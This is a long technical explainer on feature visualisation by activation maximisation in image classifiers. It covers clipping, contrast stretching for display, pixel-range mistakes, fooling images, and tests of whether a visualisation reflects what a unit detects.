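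Adam largely removes one of these two factors, because it moves t by about the learning rate however small the gradient is. The pixel then changes about 25 times more slowly, instead of 640 times. If each pixel had its own t, Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 would need about 92 steps to bring a pixel from 0.99 back to mid-grey, once its running averages had adjusted to the new direction. That would take up nearly all of a 100-step run but only a small part of a 2,560-step one. Lucid's waves are shared between pixels, so a change driven mainly by neighbouring pixels can also bring a saturated one back.

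### What do Yosinski and colleagues mean by clipping?

Yosinski and colleagues use "clipping" differently, to mean setting pixels to zero, which in their network represents the average colour of the training images. One version zeroes pixels with a small norm over the three colour channels, and the other zeroes pixels that contribute little to the activation. They estimate a pixel's contribution by multiplying each of its colour values by the corresponding gradient entry and taking the absolute value of the sum.

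They introduced it because nearly every pixel has a nonzero gradient, so even pixels unrelated to the main object develop some pattern that slightly raises the activation. The third and fourth pixels do this in the clipped run.

If we applied their second version to the four-pixel unit after every step, removing the half of the pixels with the smallest contributions, the third and fourth pixels would go back to grey each time and never build up. With range clipping as well, the image would end at (1, 1, 0, 0), with an activation of 4.0. It would clearly show the unit's two strong preferences but give no sign of the weak ones.

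Yosinski and colleagues use a third measure against extreme pixel values, L2 decay, which multiplies the whole image by a number slightly below 1 after every step. They count extreme values, high-frequency patterns and repeated motifs that don't form a whole among the "hacks" that raise an activation without producing anything like a natural image. They think decay tends to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. Such isolated values are uncommon in photographs and don't help people understand the unit.

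Their choice of settings suggests that decay wasn't essential. They tried 300 random combinations of decay, blurring and the two kinds of clipping, and picked four by looking at the results. Two of the four have no decay. The one they considered best shrinks the image by only 0.01% per step, uses neither kind of clipping, and blurs the image every four steps. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which also weakens isolated extreme pixels, so it may have made decay unnecessary.

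Gradient clipping, unlike pixel clipping, limits the length of the gradient, and is usually used when training a network. For example, when Dai and colleagues trained their robot controllers, they shortened any gradient with an L2 length above 0.5 to 0.5. In activation maximisation, this would prevent very long steps, but it wouldn't keep the pixels in the valid range, because many short steps in the same direction can still take them out of it.

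## Can the final picture show contrast that the network never saw?

The final picture can show contrast that the network never received, because many programs stretch the finished image's values for display. A pattern that changed the pixels by only a few brightness levels can then look bold on a screen. This rescaling happens after optimisation has ended, so it has no effect on the unit. It can also reduce contrast, making the image look flatter than the one the network received.

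In izgzhen's copy of Mordvintsev's notebook, a function called visstd does the stretching:

shown value = 0.5 + 0.1 × (value - mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation cover all the pixel values in the finished image. On the display scale, 0 is black and 1 is white. A second function clips values to this range and converts them to a scale of 0 to 255. Whatever happened during the run, the final picture has a mid-grey average and a standard deviation of 25.5 brightness levels, apart from small changes caused by clipping.

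Chollet also used a factor of 0.1 in 2016. His newer example uses 0.15, which gives a standard deviation of about 38 levels. (A comment in that code calls 0.15 the variance, but the code uses it as the standard deviation.) The program then crops 25 pixels from each side, so the visible part may have slightly more or less contrast.

Stretching is useful because Mordvintsev's run starts from a flat grey, and many of his pictures would be too faint to read without it. But the stretching factor is different for every image, and the programs don't print it.

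### How much contrast does the display add?

In Mordvintsev's plain version, 20 steps of 1.0 can shift the image by at most about 20 levels RMS, but the displayed picture always has a contrast of 25.5 levels RMS. If the steps partly cancel and the actual shift is 5 levels, the picture has about five times the contrast that the network received.

The next table gives calculated values for this recipe and for fchollet's, in brightness levels out of 255. The values hold if the gradient's mean is close to zero, and they exclude the starting noise except in the rows where only that noise remains.

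| Recipe | What happened in the run | Contrast in the network | Contrast shown | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mordvintsev | All steps in the same direction | 20 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| Mordvintsev | Steps at right angles to each other | 4.5 | 25.5 | 5.7 |
| Mordvintsev | Gradient always zero | 0.29 | 25.5 | 88 |
| fchollet | All steps in the same direction | 122 | 38 | 0.31 |
| fchollet | Steps at right angles to each other | 22 | 38 | 1.7 |
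| fchollet | Gradient always zero | 9.2 | 38 | 4.2 |

When the gradient is always zero, the finished image is the starting noise. In Mordvintsev's program this noise spans less than one brightness level, which is too little to see on a screen, but visstd would turn it into obvious static. A viewer might think that the unit responds to speckles, although the unit had no influence on the image.

fchollet's program can lower the contrast instead. If all 30 steps point the same way, the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.96 on a scale where black is -1 and white is 1. If they also follow a bell curve, about 30% of them lie outside the valid range. A pixel value of 2 is far beyond white, yet the display would show it as a light grey of 207. The picture looks like a perfectly ordinary image, and we can't tell from it that the network received something no photograph could contain.

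### Why does every unit look equally vivid?

Dividing the gradient by its standard deviation already hides how sensitive a unit is, and rescaling the image for display also hides how strong a pattern the run produced. fchollet's example ends with an 8 by 8 grid of pictures, one for each of the first 64 filters in a layer, and rescales each picture separately. One filter's steps might have added up to a strong pattern while another's mostly cancelled, but both pictures get the same contrast. If the program used one factor for all 64, the second picture would look fainter. Printing each image's standard deviation before rescaling would also show the difference.

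The four-pixel unit, f = 3a + b - 0.1c + 0.1d, illustrates this loss. Starting from mid-grey and without clipping, its pixel values stay in the proportions 3, 1, -0.1 and 0.1. Mordvintsev's display function shows them at about 169, 128, 105 and 109 out of 255. The displayed picture is the same after one step, when the activation is 0.82, and after 100 steps, when it is 81.7.

The picture also shows two of the pixels wrongly. The unit responds more strongly when the second pixel is bright, but the picture shows that pixel as mid-grey. The fourth pixel got slightly brighter during the run but appears dark. Both errors occur because visstd subtracts the image's mean. This is the same mistake as subtracting the mean from the gradient, made at the end instead of at every step.

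Subtracting the mean does little harm in a large image with about as much brightening as darkening, because the mean hardly changes. It does more harm for units that respond to overall brightness. If a run makes every pixel 15 levels brighter and adds a pattern with a standard deviation of 5 levels, the display removes the 15 levels and multiplies the pattern by five. An overall tint survives, though, because the function subtracts a single mean across all three colours.

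### What gets lost when a program clips only at display?

Mordvintsev's DeepDream function, in izgzhen's copy, clips pixel values to 0–255 when it shows the picture, without stretching them. Keras' *Deep Dream* does the same when it saves the file. Neither program clips during the run, so the network can respond to values that the final picture doesn't contain.

For example, the Keras program starts from a photograph of a sky. Its three rounds of 20 steps can change a typical pixel value by up to 0.6 on the scale from -1 to 1. Suppose a bright cloud has the value 0.9 and the run adds stripes that alternate between 1.1 and 1.5. The network receives clear stripes, but the saved picture shows a plain white cloud because saving clips every value above 1 to white.

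If the image is clipped only for display, the reported activation is that of the unclipped image. After 100 steps without clipping, the four-pixel unit's image is (24.5, 8.2, -0.8, 0.8), with an activation of 81.7. Clipping it for display gives (1, 1, -0.8, 0.8), which has an activation of about 4.2. For this unit, clipping after every step would have produced the same picture. In a real network it might not, because each gradient depends on the current image, including any out-of-range pixel values.

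Stretching the values before clipping them, as visstd and fchollet's program do, usually discards very little. Mordvintsev's visstd clips values more than 5 standard deviations from the mean, and fchollet's program clips those more than 3.3 away. If the values follow a bell curve, fewer than one in a thousand lie beyond either limit.

But if a single neuron responds only to a small patch, so that the pattern fills 1% of the image and the rest is flat, the strongest values in the patch are about 10 standard deviations from the mean. Mordvintsev's display would show everything from half that strength upwards as pure black or white, so we couldn't see which parts of the pattern the run had strengthened most.

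### VGG19 with InceptionV3's pixel range

The network's input can also have much less contrast than the final picture when nobody meant to rescale anything, as in the blog post *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*. Its author wrote it around October 2021 as a project for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an AI safety course, and wanted to reproduce the method without relying on a large library.

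The program loads VGG19, an image classifier from 2014, but prepares the start image with InceptionV3's preprocessing function. It clips the pixel values to the range -1 to 1 after every step and converts them back at the end with 255 × (value + 1) / 2. This reverses the preprocessing, so the picture looks normal.

VGG19 takes pixels on the 255-level scale, with the average colour subtracted and the colours in the order blue, green, red. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.applications.vgg19.preprocess_input* produces this format. The VGG19 documentation for OpenVINO, a software toolkit, lists the averages as 103.939 for blue, 116.779 for green and 123.68 for red.

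On this scale, the range from -1 to 1 spans only 2 of the 255 brightness levels, and the final conversion multiplied the contrast by 127.5. The program also left the colours in their original order, so the network treated red values as blue and vice versa. An orange patch in the finished picture was therefore a very faint blue patch in the network's input.

This mistake is easy to make. The code closely resembles TensorFlow's DeepDream tutorial, which says any pre-trained model will work if readers adjust the layer names, but doesn't mention adjusting the pixel range. The range is correct for the post's last example, which uses InceptionV3.

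More experienced people also get the pixel range wrong. The guide to importing models into Lucid calls this "the single most common cause of feature visualization bugs". The code still runs, but the pictures are off. Lucid's *Failure Modes* adds that the correct range often isn't documented, and suggests looking for a script that runs the model on ordinary images to see what range it uses.

Chollet's 2016 post seems to contain a related slip. It describes its start image as grey with some noise, with values from 128 to 148. The code doesn't subtract the averages before passing these values to VGG16, which uses the same scale as VGG19. The start image is therefore nearly white on the network's scale, and most of its red values are beyond the valid range. The finished image doesn't show this because the display function recentres it on mid-grey.

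To correct the 50-line program, we would use VGG19's preparation function and clip each colour to its own range, for example about -124 to 131 for red. The step size would have to increase from 0.1 to 12.75 to cover the same share of the range. At the end, the program would add the averages back and restore the colour order.

### Can VGG19 see anything at such low contrast?

Networks like VGG19 can hardly recognise objects at 1% contrast. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, tested thirteen networks, including VGG19, on 50,000 photographs whose contrast they reduced by blending each one with mid-grey. At 1% contrast, a photograph's values span about 2.5 levels, slightly more than the 50-line program allows. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner report that all thirteen networks were at chance level at this contrast. VGG16, a close relative of VGG19,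 named the right class for 70% of the photographs at full contrast, 15% at 5% and about 1% at 1%.

The network may still extract some information at very low contrast. In an easier test with 16 categories, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that VGG-16 was right 17.5% of the time at 1% contrast, where guessing would give 6.25%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet were at chance. The photographs still contain enough information to recognise many of the objects, because VGG16 got half of them right at 1% contrast after Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner trained it further on photographs with random contrast. The 50-line program uses the original weights, which lack this extra training.

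Activation maximisation needs only a gradient that points in a useful direction, even if the network doesn't recognise anything in the image. In a ReLU network without biases, reducing the contrast doesn't change the gradient. A run at a small fraction of the contrast would then produce a fainter version of the same pattern, and multiplying it by 127.5 would do no harm.

VGG19's biases stay the same size when the input values shrink. If the image is never more than one level from the average colour, the biases largely determine which ReLUs are on, and the faint pattern can switch only those already close to their threshold. The gradient should therefore stay close to the one for a plain image of the average colour.

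Such a run could miss the interaction between the two pixels in the earlier unit, f = a + 2ab. On the full range, ten steps of 0.1 brightened the second pixel to 0.47. If we make each step 127.5 times smaller and multiply the result by 127.5 for display, we calculate that the first pixel appears at 1.00 and the second at only 0.007. The unit would then appear to respond to a single pixel. Similarly, a low-contrast run on a real network may show what raises the activation of a nearly uniform image, but not the combinations that matter once the pattern is strong.

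Some units might give no picture, because their output and gradient are zero on a nearly uniform image. The 50-line program adds no small constant to its divisor, so it would then divide by zero and lose the image.

### What does the match with OpenAI Microscope show?

The author compared the program's picture of unit 4 in the layer block4_conv1 with OpenAI Microscope's. The two weren't identical, but the author recognised the same feature in both, despite the wrong scale.

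The two pictures come from very different programs. OpenAI says it used Lucid for all the visualisations in Microscope, and Lucid normally uses Adam to adjust the waves that make up an image, instead of taking a few normalised steps on the pixels. If both programs arrived at the same pattern, the pattern probably comes from the network rather than from the step size, the start image or the contrast. For this unit, the gradient near the average colour seems to point towards much the same pattern that a run at full contrast produces.

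Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018) provide some indirect support for this in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*. They checked which filter responded most strongly at each position as they lowered a photograph's contrast. In the first five convolutional layers of VGG-19, the strongest filter stayed the same in 58 to 79% of cases. But they compared only contrast levels at which the network predicted the same class, which leaves out many of the faintest images. Their measurements also don't reach block4_conv1, which is the ninth convolutional layer.

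The match is weak evidence that the program works for other units. The author made one comparison, by eye, and doesn't report how many units they tried. Since both programs used the same kind of network, their pictures could also share patterns that come from its pooling layers rather than from what the unit learned.

We also can't learn anything about contrast or colour from the match. People recognise a pattern of curves or dots whether it is strong or faint, and often when its colours are wrong, so someone comparing the two pictures could easily overlook a 127.5-fold error. A commenter under the post said that interpreting images seems easy mostly because people are already so good at it, and someone replied wondering how much of the work humans were doing.

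A more direct check would be to preprocess the saved picture correctly for VGG19, run it through the network and measure unit 4's activation. During the optimisation, the unit responded to a much fainter image with red and blue swapped, so a high activation then doesn't guarantee a high activation for the saved picture.

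## When does an image look like a feature without being one?

An image can raise a unit's activation without showing what the unit detects in photographs. People who look at a finished visualisation tend to draw three conclusions from it at once:

- The image strongly activates the unit.
- The pattern they can see in it is what activates the unit.
- The unit responds to the same pattern in real photographs.

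Successful optimisation shows only that the image activates the unit. The program measures the activation directly at every step, but it doesn't test whether removing the visible pattern lowers the activation, or which photographs activate the unit.

The measured activation applies only to the image the network received, not to a version stretched for display. A run can also fail, as most MACO runs did when Görgün and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50.

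The four-pixel unit, f = 3a + b - 0.1c + 0.1d, shows how a visible pattern can mislead. After 123 clipped steps, its image is (1, 1, -1, 1), with an activation of 4.2. Most people would first notice the black pixel among three white ones, but turning it grey would only lower the activation to 4.1.

A pattern can also be responsible for the activation and still not matter in photographs. Take a made-up unit with the activation

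f = u + 4v

where u is the strength of an edge and v the strength of a fine checkerboard. Suppose edges in photographs have strengths from 0 to 1, while the checkerboard never exceeds 0.01. Starting from flat grey, gradient ascent adds four times as much checkerboard as edge. When the total change has a length of 1, u is 0.24 and v is 0.97, and the checkerboard accounts for 94% of the activation. In photographs it adds at most 0.04, whereas the edge adds up to 1. In practice this unit is an edge detector, but its picture shows a checkerboard.

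### Why can a network be confident about an image nobody recognises?

Chollet generated an image to which VGG16 gave a 99.9% probability of being a sea snake, but the image was unrecognisable. In case this was a fluke, he tried again with "magpie". The new image resembled a magpie only in local textures, such as feathers and possibly a beak or two. He concluded that we shouldn't assume a network understands what a magpie looks like just because it classifies magpies accurately.

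A probability of 99.9% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because lowering the other classes' scores increases it too. If the other 999 classes all have the same score, "sea snake" reaches 99.9% when its score is 13.8 higher than theirs (a calculated figure), whether its own score rose or theirs fell.

Maximising the raw score avoids this problem, but the image may not show what is unique about the unit. Nguyen and colleagues explain in their 2019 survey that an image for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Another unit in the layer can even have a higher activation than the target.

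*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) systematically studied unrecognisable images using LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which classifies photographs into 1,000 classes. Some of the images came from gradient ascent, but most came from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps an image if it scores higher for some class than any earlier one. One version of the algorithm changed single pixels, and another changed small formulas that draw the image, which tend to produce symmetrical and repeated shapes.

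| Network | Method | Length of run | Confidence in the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Evolving pixels | 200 generations | Median 99.99% |
| LeNet | Evolving formulas | 200 generations | Median 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Evolving pixels | 20,000 generations | Median 21.59%, but at least 99% for 45 classes |
| AlexNet | Evolving formulas | 5,000 generations | Median 88.11% |
| AlexNet | Gradient ascent | Until confidence reached 99.99% | 99.99% |

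The confidence figure for gradient ascent is only the threshold at which the runs stopped. The important result is that the images were still mostly unrecognisable when the runs reached it. Adding regularisation (penalties or other limits that favour natural-looking images) made the images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

Many of the images did share features with their class. The evolved starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image has red stitching on a white background. People wouldn't have guessed these classes, but once they know the class, they can often see why the network gave that label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier only needs features that distinguish one class from the others, so an image can score highly without containing a whole object. They also suggest that the set of images a network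 assigns to a class may be far larger than the set of photographs of that class, so many strange images could score highly.

These images are partly specific to one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the photograph classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested the images evolved for each copy on the other. The two copies chose the same class for 64.4% of the images on average, but both were more than 99% confident for only 6.1%.

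### Do repeated fragments mean that the network learned only fragments?

Many of the evolved images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition contributed to it. They took this as a sign that networks learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of objects.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest another possible reason in their 2019 survey. A program that changes each pixel separately can raise the score for "bell pepper" more easily by adding another patch of shiny green skin than by arranging one whole pepper. The repetition may therefore come from the optimisation.

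In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi drew nearly the opposite conclusion from images. Their images for "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" had the right colours and markings in all four networks, and they inferred that the class outputs capture global structure, not just local texture. But one network, MobileNet, produced clusters of repeated ladybirds and butterflies, which they attributed to its reliance on local features. An image alone can't show whether a unit responds to global structure, because a unit that responds to wing patterns anywhere in the image and a unit that responds to whole butterflies could both produce an image full of wings.

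Zhu and Cangelosi, who avoided optimising raw pixels without constraints, say that it typically gives unnatural images that resemble "neural illusions". The problem that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2014 therefore persists in newer networks.

What a person sees in an image can also be largely irrelevant to the network's response. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of one photograph until the responses in the layer before the class outputs nearly matched those for a different photograph. The changed photograph still looked almost the same as the original.

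### Does a network process synthetic images like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reported that synthetic images of a class mostly don't activate the same units in earlier layers as photographs of that class. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to make images for the class outputs of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They chose class outputs because we know what each of those units should respond to. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

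To test this, they recorded each layer's responses to synthetic images and photographs. They compared the responses to pairs of images by rank correlation, which measures how closely the units' order from weakest to strongest response matches between the two images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

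Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, meaning the synthetic cat was about as different from photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity increased in the last third. Other similarity measures gave the same results.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for the class outputs of this network. They accept that a useful visualisation might differ from photographs in the lowest layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges. But the mismatch extends well into the layers that respond to more complex patterns.

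Some patterns in a synthetic image may be relevant to photographs even when the image's similarity score is low. The image might contain a realistic cat's ear, repeated twenty times in odd colours with no background. Most of a layer's responses could then differ from those for a photograph, even if the class output responds to cats' ears in both. A low score is a reason to distrust the image as a whole, but it doesn't identify which parts are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a high score wouldn't prove the image trustworthy either.

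They also show that someone with access to a model can alter it to make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What can the best image predict about other images?

Suppose activation maximisation worked perfectly, and we had the exact images that activate a unit most and least, along with their activations. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether this would let us predict the unit's activation for a new image. They considered predicting it exactly, predicting it within a given error, and only deciding whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

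They proved that none of these is possible with any guarantee for neural networks in general. Guessing the value halfway between the two extremes is off by at most half the range, and in the worst case no way of reading the two images does better.

The same holds for much simpler functions, including linear ones with more than one input. We can check this with the four-pixel unit and another made-up unit whose weights differ but have the same signs. All values are for pixels between -1 and 1.

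| | Four-pixel unit | Other unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3a + b - 0.1c + 0.1d | 0.1a + 0.1b - 3c + d |
| Image with the highest activation | (1, 1, -1, 1) | (1, 1, -1, 1) |
| Highest activation | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Image with the lowest activation | (-1, -1, 1, -1) | (-1, -1, 1, -1) |
| Lowest activation | -4.2 | -4.2 |
| Activation for the image (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2.9 | -2.9 |

The visualisations are identical, but the two units respond in opposite ways to the image in the last row. Someone with only the visualisations couldn't tell whether that image would strongly activate a given unit or suppress it.

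Geirhos and colleagues found that we are guaranteed to be able to predict the activation only under strong assumptions. We can predict it if it is constant or is a linear function of a single input. If we know that it changes slowly enough from one image to another, we can also tell whether it is closer to its highest or lowest value.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that predictions usually fail. A unit in a trained network isn't an arbitrary function, and people predict some responses better with visualisations than without. The proofs also assume that we have only the two extreme images. If we saved the images after four steps of 0.1, we could easily tell the units in the table apart. The four-pixel unit's image would have a nearly white first pixel and a grey third pixel, while the other unit's image would have a grey first pixel and a dark third pixel (-0.79).

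### What do untrained networks produce?

Networks with random weights can produce regular patterns too. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 2009 Jarrett and colleagues followed the gradient of the input to find the best input for units in such networks. The results were often regular waves, which look like evenly spaced stripes.

Saxe and colleagues proved why this happens for one simple type of unit. The unit slides a small filter across the image, squares the filter's response at each position and adds up the squares. Among images with the same norm, the one that activates the unit most is a single wave, with one direction and one spacing, even if the filter is random noise. If the filter responds most to uniform brightness, that image is uniform instead. The result is exact if the filter wraps around at the edges of the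 image, and nearly exact for large images if it doesn't.

A random filter responds to some waves a little more strongly than to others, and squaring increases the difference. If three waves of equal contrast produce filter responses of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, they contribute 1.00, 1.21 and 0.81 to the activation. For a fixed norm, the image with the highest activation has all its contrast in the second wave, even though the filter responds to that wave only slightly more strongly than to the others.

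The stripes look cleaner after more steps. If we start with equal amounts of the three waves and take small gradient steps without clipping, we calculate that by the time the wave with the response of 1.0 has grown 100-fold, the favoured wave will have grown 263-fold and the weakest 42-fold. A short run therefore gives a mixture, and it takes a much longer one to produce almost pure stripes.

Architecture and settings can produce regular structure, such as stripes, without any training. The stripes reflect something true about the unit, because the same stripes in a photograph would also activate it, but they aren't evidence that the network learned to detect them. Untrained responses can still be useful. In Jarrett and colleagues' experiments, a classifier with random filters recognised 53% of the images in a standard test, compared with 54.2% for one with trained filters.

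Zhu and Cangelosi found wave-like patterns in the early layers of MobileNet, and honeycombs, grids and checkerboards in its middle layers. They suggest that networks trained on photographs learn features that mirror structures in the natural world. That may be true of the fur and eyes they saw in deeper layers, but some of the stripes and grids might also appear in an untrained copy of the network, so they aren't necessarily learned features.

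Even untrained networks can produce something like a face. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and found that, on average, 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images. They then searched for these units' preferred images in two ways. One method added up bright and dark blobs, weighted by the unit's response to them, and repeated this 100 times. The other used an image generator trained on photographs. Both produced face-like arrangements.

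The generator may have made its images more face-like, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the blobs didn't come from photographs. The units also responded more to new sets of faces than to other objects. But Baek and colleagues had selected these units for their response to faces, so we shouldn't expect a face from a typical untrained unit.

Reconstruction, which tries to recover an image from a layer's responses, also provides indirect evidence. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reports that untrained networks gave better reconstructions than trained networks with the same architecture. The original image supplies the structure there, so the result doesn't show what the networks would produce from noise.

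None of these experiments ran gradient ascent on the pixels of a deep untrained classifier. Muzellec and colleagues found checkerboards in the gradients of untrained networks, which suggests that images made this way would also contain fine regular patterns, but we can't infer from this how closely they would resemble images from a trained network.

### Does optimisation separate causes from correlates?

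Olah and colleagues argue in *Feature Visualization* that activation maximisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely correlates with the cause. This is the main argument for the method, and the bird on the branch illustrates it.

This is an advantage over photographs, as the dumbbells with an arm attached showed. But the argument doesn't establish how much each pattern contributes. Normalisation gives weak units steps of the same size as strong ones, a long clipped run can make weak pixels as vivid as strong ones, and display rescaling can make a faint pattern look bold.

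A pattern can also raise the activation without being necessary for it. For one channel of GoogLeNet, the image that Olah and colleagues optimised in the usual way showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might infer that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. The channel turned out to respond mainly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

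Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off that weakens their argument. Using little regularisation makes the image less likely to contain misleading correlations, but also less connected to how the network behaves on real images. Strong regularisation makes the image look more realistic, but some of what it shows may be there only because it usually appears in photographs. The argument about causes is therefore less reliable for the realistic images that people find convincing than for the noisy ones that hardly anyone can interpret.

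*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested whether people can learn what causes a unit to activate from feature visualisations. Participants predicted how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change the unit's activation. If the visualisations show what causes the activation, they should help with this task.

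The visualisations helped a little. Participants were right 68% of the time with visualisations made by Olah's method and 60% of the time without any, with uncertainties of 4 and 3 percentage points. The images therefore contain some information about causes, but simpler alternatives helped about as much, so this experiment gives no evidence that optimisation provides more. Zhu and Cangelosi nevertheless repeated the claim about causes and correlates in 2025 without qualifying it.

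### Adversarially trained networks give clearer images

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. For each training image, a program finds a small change that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible, and the network then learns to classify the changed image correctly. Engstrom and colleagues allowed changes with an L2 length of up to 3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an RMS change of about two brightness levels out of 255.

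They trained one ResNet-50 this way and another normally, and maximised units in the layer before the class outputs. They took 200 steps of size 1 without regularisation. If each step has an L2 length of 1, the image can move by at most 52% of the pixel range, which is close to the limit for TensorFlow's tutorial.

The ordinary network's images mostly looked meaningless and often resembled the start image. The adversarially trained network's images showed recognisable objects and textures, and different start images led to the same concept for a given unit. The test photographs that activated a unit most also contained that concept. The architecture and optimisation settings were the same for both networks, so the improvement must have come from the training.

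The edge-and-checkerboard unit shows why this might work. Because its weight for the checkerboard is 4, a tiny change to the image can alter the activation a lot, and adversarial training penalises such sensitivity. If training reduced the weight to 0.1, gradient ascent would add ten times as much edge as checkerboard, and the picture would then show what the unit responds to in photographs.

This is good evidence that activation maximisation can produce images that correspond to what a unit detects, but Engstrom and colleagues judged the match with photographs by eye. The adversarially trained network was also right only 57.9% of the time on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Its pictures may not help us understand the ordinary network, because the two may rely on different patterns.

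Engstrom and colleagues criticise regularisation because it makes the model's effect on an image hard to separate from that of our assumptions about what images should look like. Adversarial training also builds in an assumption, namely that the network should ignore small changes that people ignore. But this assumption changes the network itself, so the image can still accurately describe the network that produced it.

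### What if a unit responds to several unrelated things?

*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) describes a neuron that responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. Activation maximisation usually produces one image per neuron, so an accurate image of a cat could leave out the cars. Someone who saw only that image could mistake the neuron for a cat detector, even though it also responds to foxes and cars.

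Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this as a fundamental limitation of studying neurons one at a time. They follow the view that a network represents many more features than it has neurons, with each feature corresponding to a combination of neurons. Activation maximisation works for combinations too, because we can use a weighted sum of several neurons as f.

A meaningful picture isn't good evidence that the network uses a combination of neurons for anything in particular, so we can't find the combinations it uses by looking for such pictures. Olah and colleagues report that random combinations often look interpretable too, although less often than single neurons do.

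Researchers still have no agreed way to measure how faithful such interpretations are to what a model computes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists this among the field's main problems and warns that some explanations may be "artifacts of human-imposed narratives".

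## How can one tell whether a pattern comes from the unit or from the settings?

We can test a saved image by measuring the unit's activation on it, comparing that value with the unit's activations on photographs, repeating the run with other settings, and changing the pattern. These checks catch different errors, so an image that passes one can still fail another.

In an invented example, units A and B are channels of the same network. A's picture shows an eye and B's shows a flower. The two look equally vivid because the program normalised the gradients and stretched the pictures' contrast for display.

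| Image | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The unit's own saved picture | 30 | 1 |
| Best of 50,000 photographs | 10 | 10 |

A's picture activates its unit three times as strongly as the best photograph does, whereas B's picture activates its unit only a tenth as strongly.

### Put the saved picture back into the network

The activation a program prints is computed from its internal array, which can be quite different from the saved picture. The program may have stretched the contrast, clipped the values at the end or used the wrong pixel range. It also rounds every value to a whole number from 0 to 255.

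To check for these errors, we load the saved file as if it were a photograph, apply the preprocessing that the network expects, and read the activation at the same place as before. We should use the file that readers will see, because JPEG compression, for instance, removes some fine detail.

After 100 steps without clipping, the four-pixel unit's activation is 81.7. But when we convert the picture produced by Mordvintsev's display function back to the range -1 to 1, we calculate an activation of only 0.98.

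Rounding matters much less here. It moves each value by at most 0.004, which changes this unit's activation by at most 0.016. In a real network, thousands of such changes could add up, so measuring the effect is safer.

The check fails if the same preprocessing mistake affects both measurements. To catch such a mistake, we can first run a few ordinary photographs through the code and see whether the network classifies them correctly. The argument for this check comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, but the check takes only one forward pass.

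### Is the activation high compared with photographs?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated each channel of GoogLeNet. Synthetic images made with Olah's method almost always activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs chosen for high activation.

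At least one photograph activates unit B ten times as strongly as the flower does, so the flower isn't what B responds to most. The run may have been too short or started from a bad point, or the pixel range may have been wrong. We can't conclude that B is unresponsive to flowers, because the activation rose from 0.1 to 1.

The picture for unit A contains something that activates the unit more than any of the 50,000 photographs does, but this may not be the eye, and it may not occur in photographs at all. For example, the edge-and-checkerboard unit from earlier reaches at most 1.04 on photographs but 4.1 on a synthetic image with a total change of length 1, and nearly all of that 4.1 comes from the checkerboard.

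The same problem occurs in a real network. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared the activations they reached in their image generator with those seen in normal use.

| Unit | Activation reached | Normal use | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | A mixture of eyes, noses, paws and fur |
| Channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | Butterfly shapes at one stage of generation, noise at two others |
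| Extracted feature 9984 | 10.6 | At most 3–4 | Diagonal strokes |

All three units activate at roughly three times the top of their normal range, but only the last gives a clear and consistent pattern. The dataset images that activate feature 9984 also share a diagonal layout, although their contents vary. This agreement is better evidence that the pattern comes from the unit than the high activation is. Channel 25 is less of a failure than it looks, because the dataset images that activate it are all of animals.

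Stopping the run once the activation matches that of real photographs doesn't guarantee a useful picture. When Borowski and colleagues tried this, the resulting images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. With their method, the patterns that people recognise mostly appeared at activations well above those of the selected photographs.

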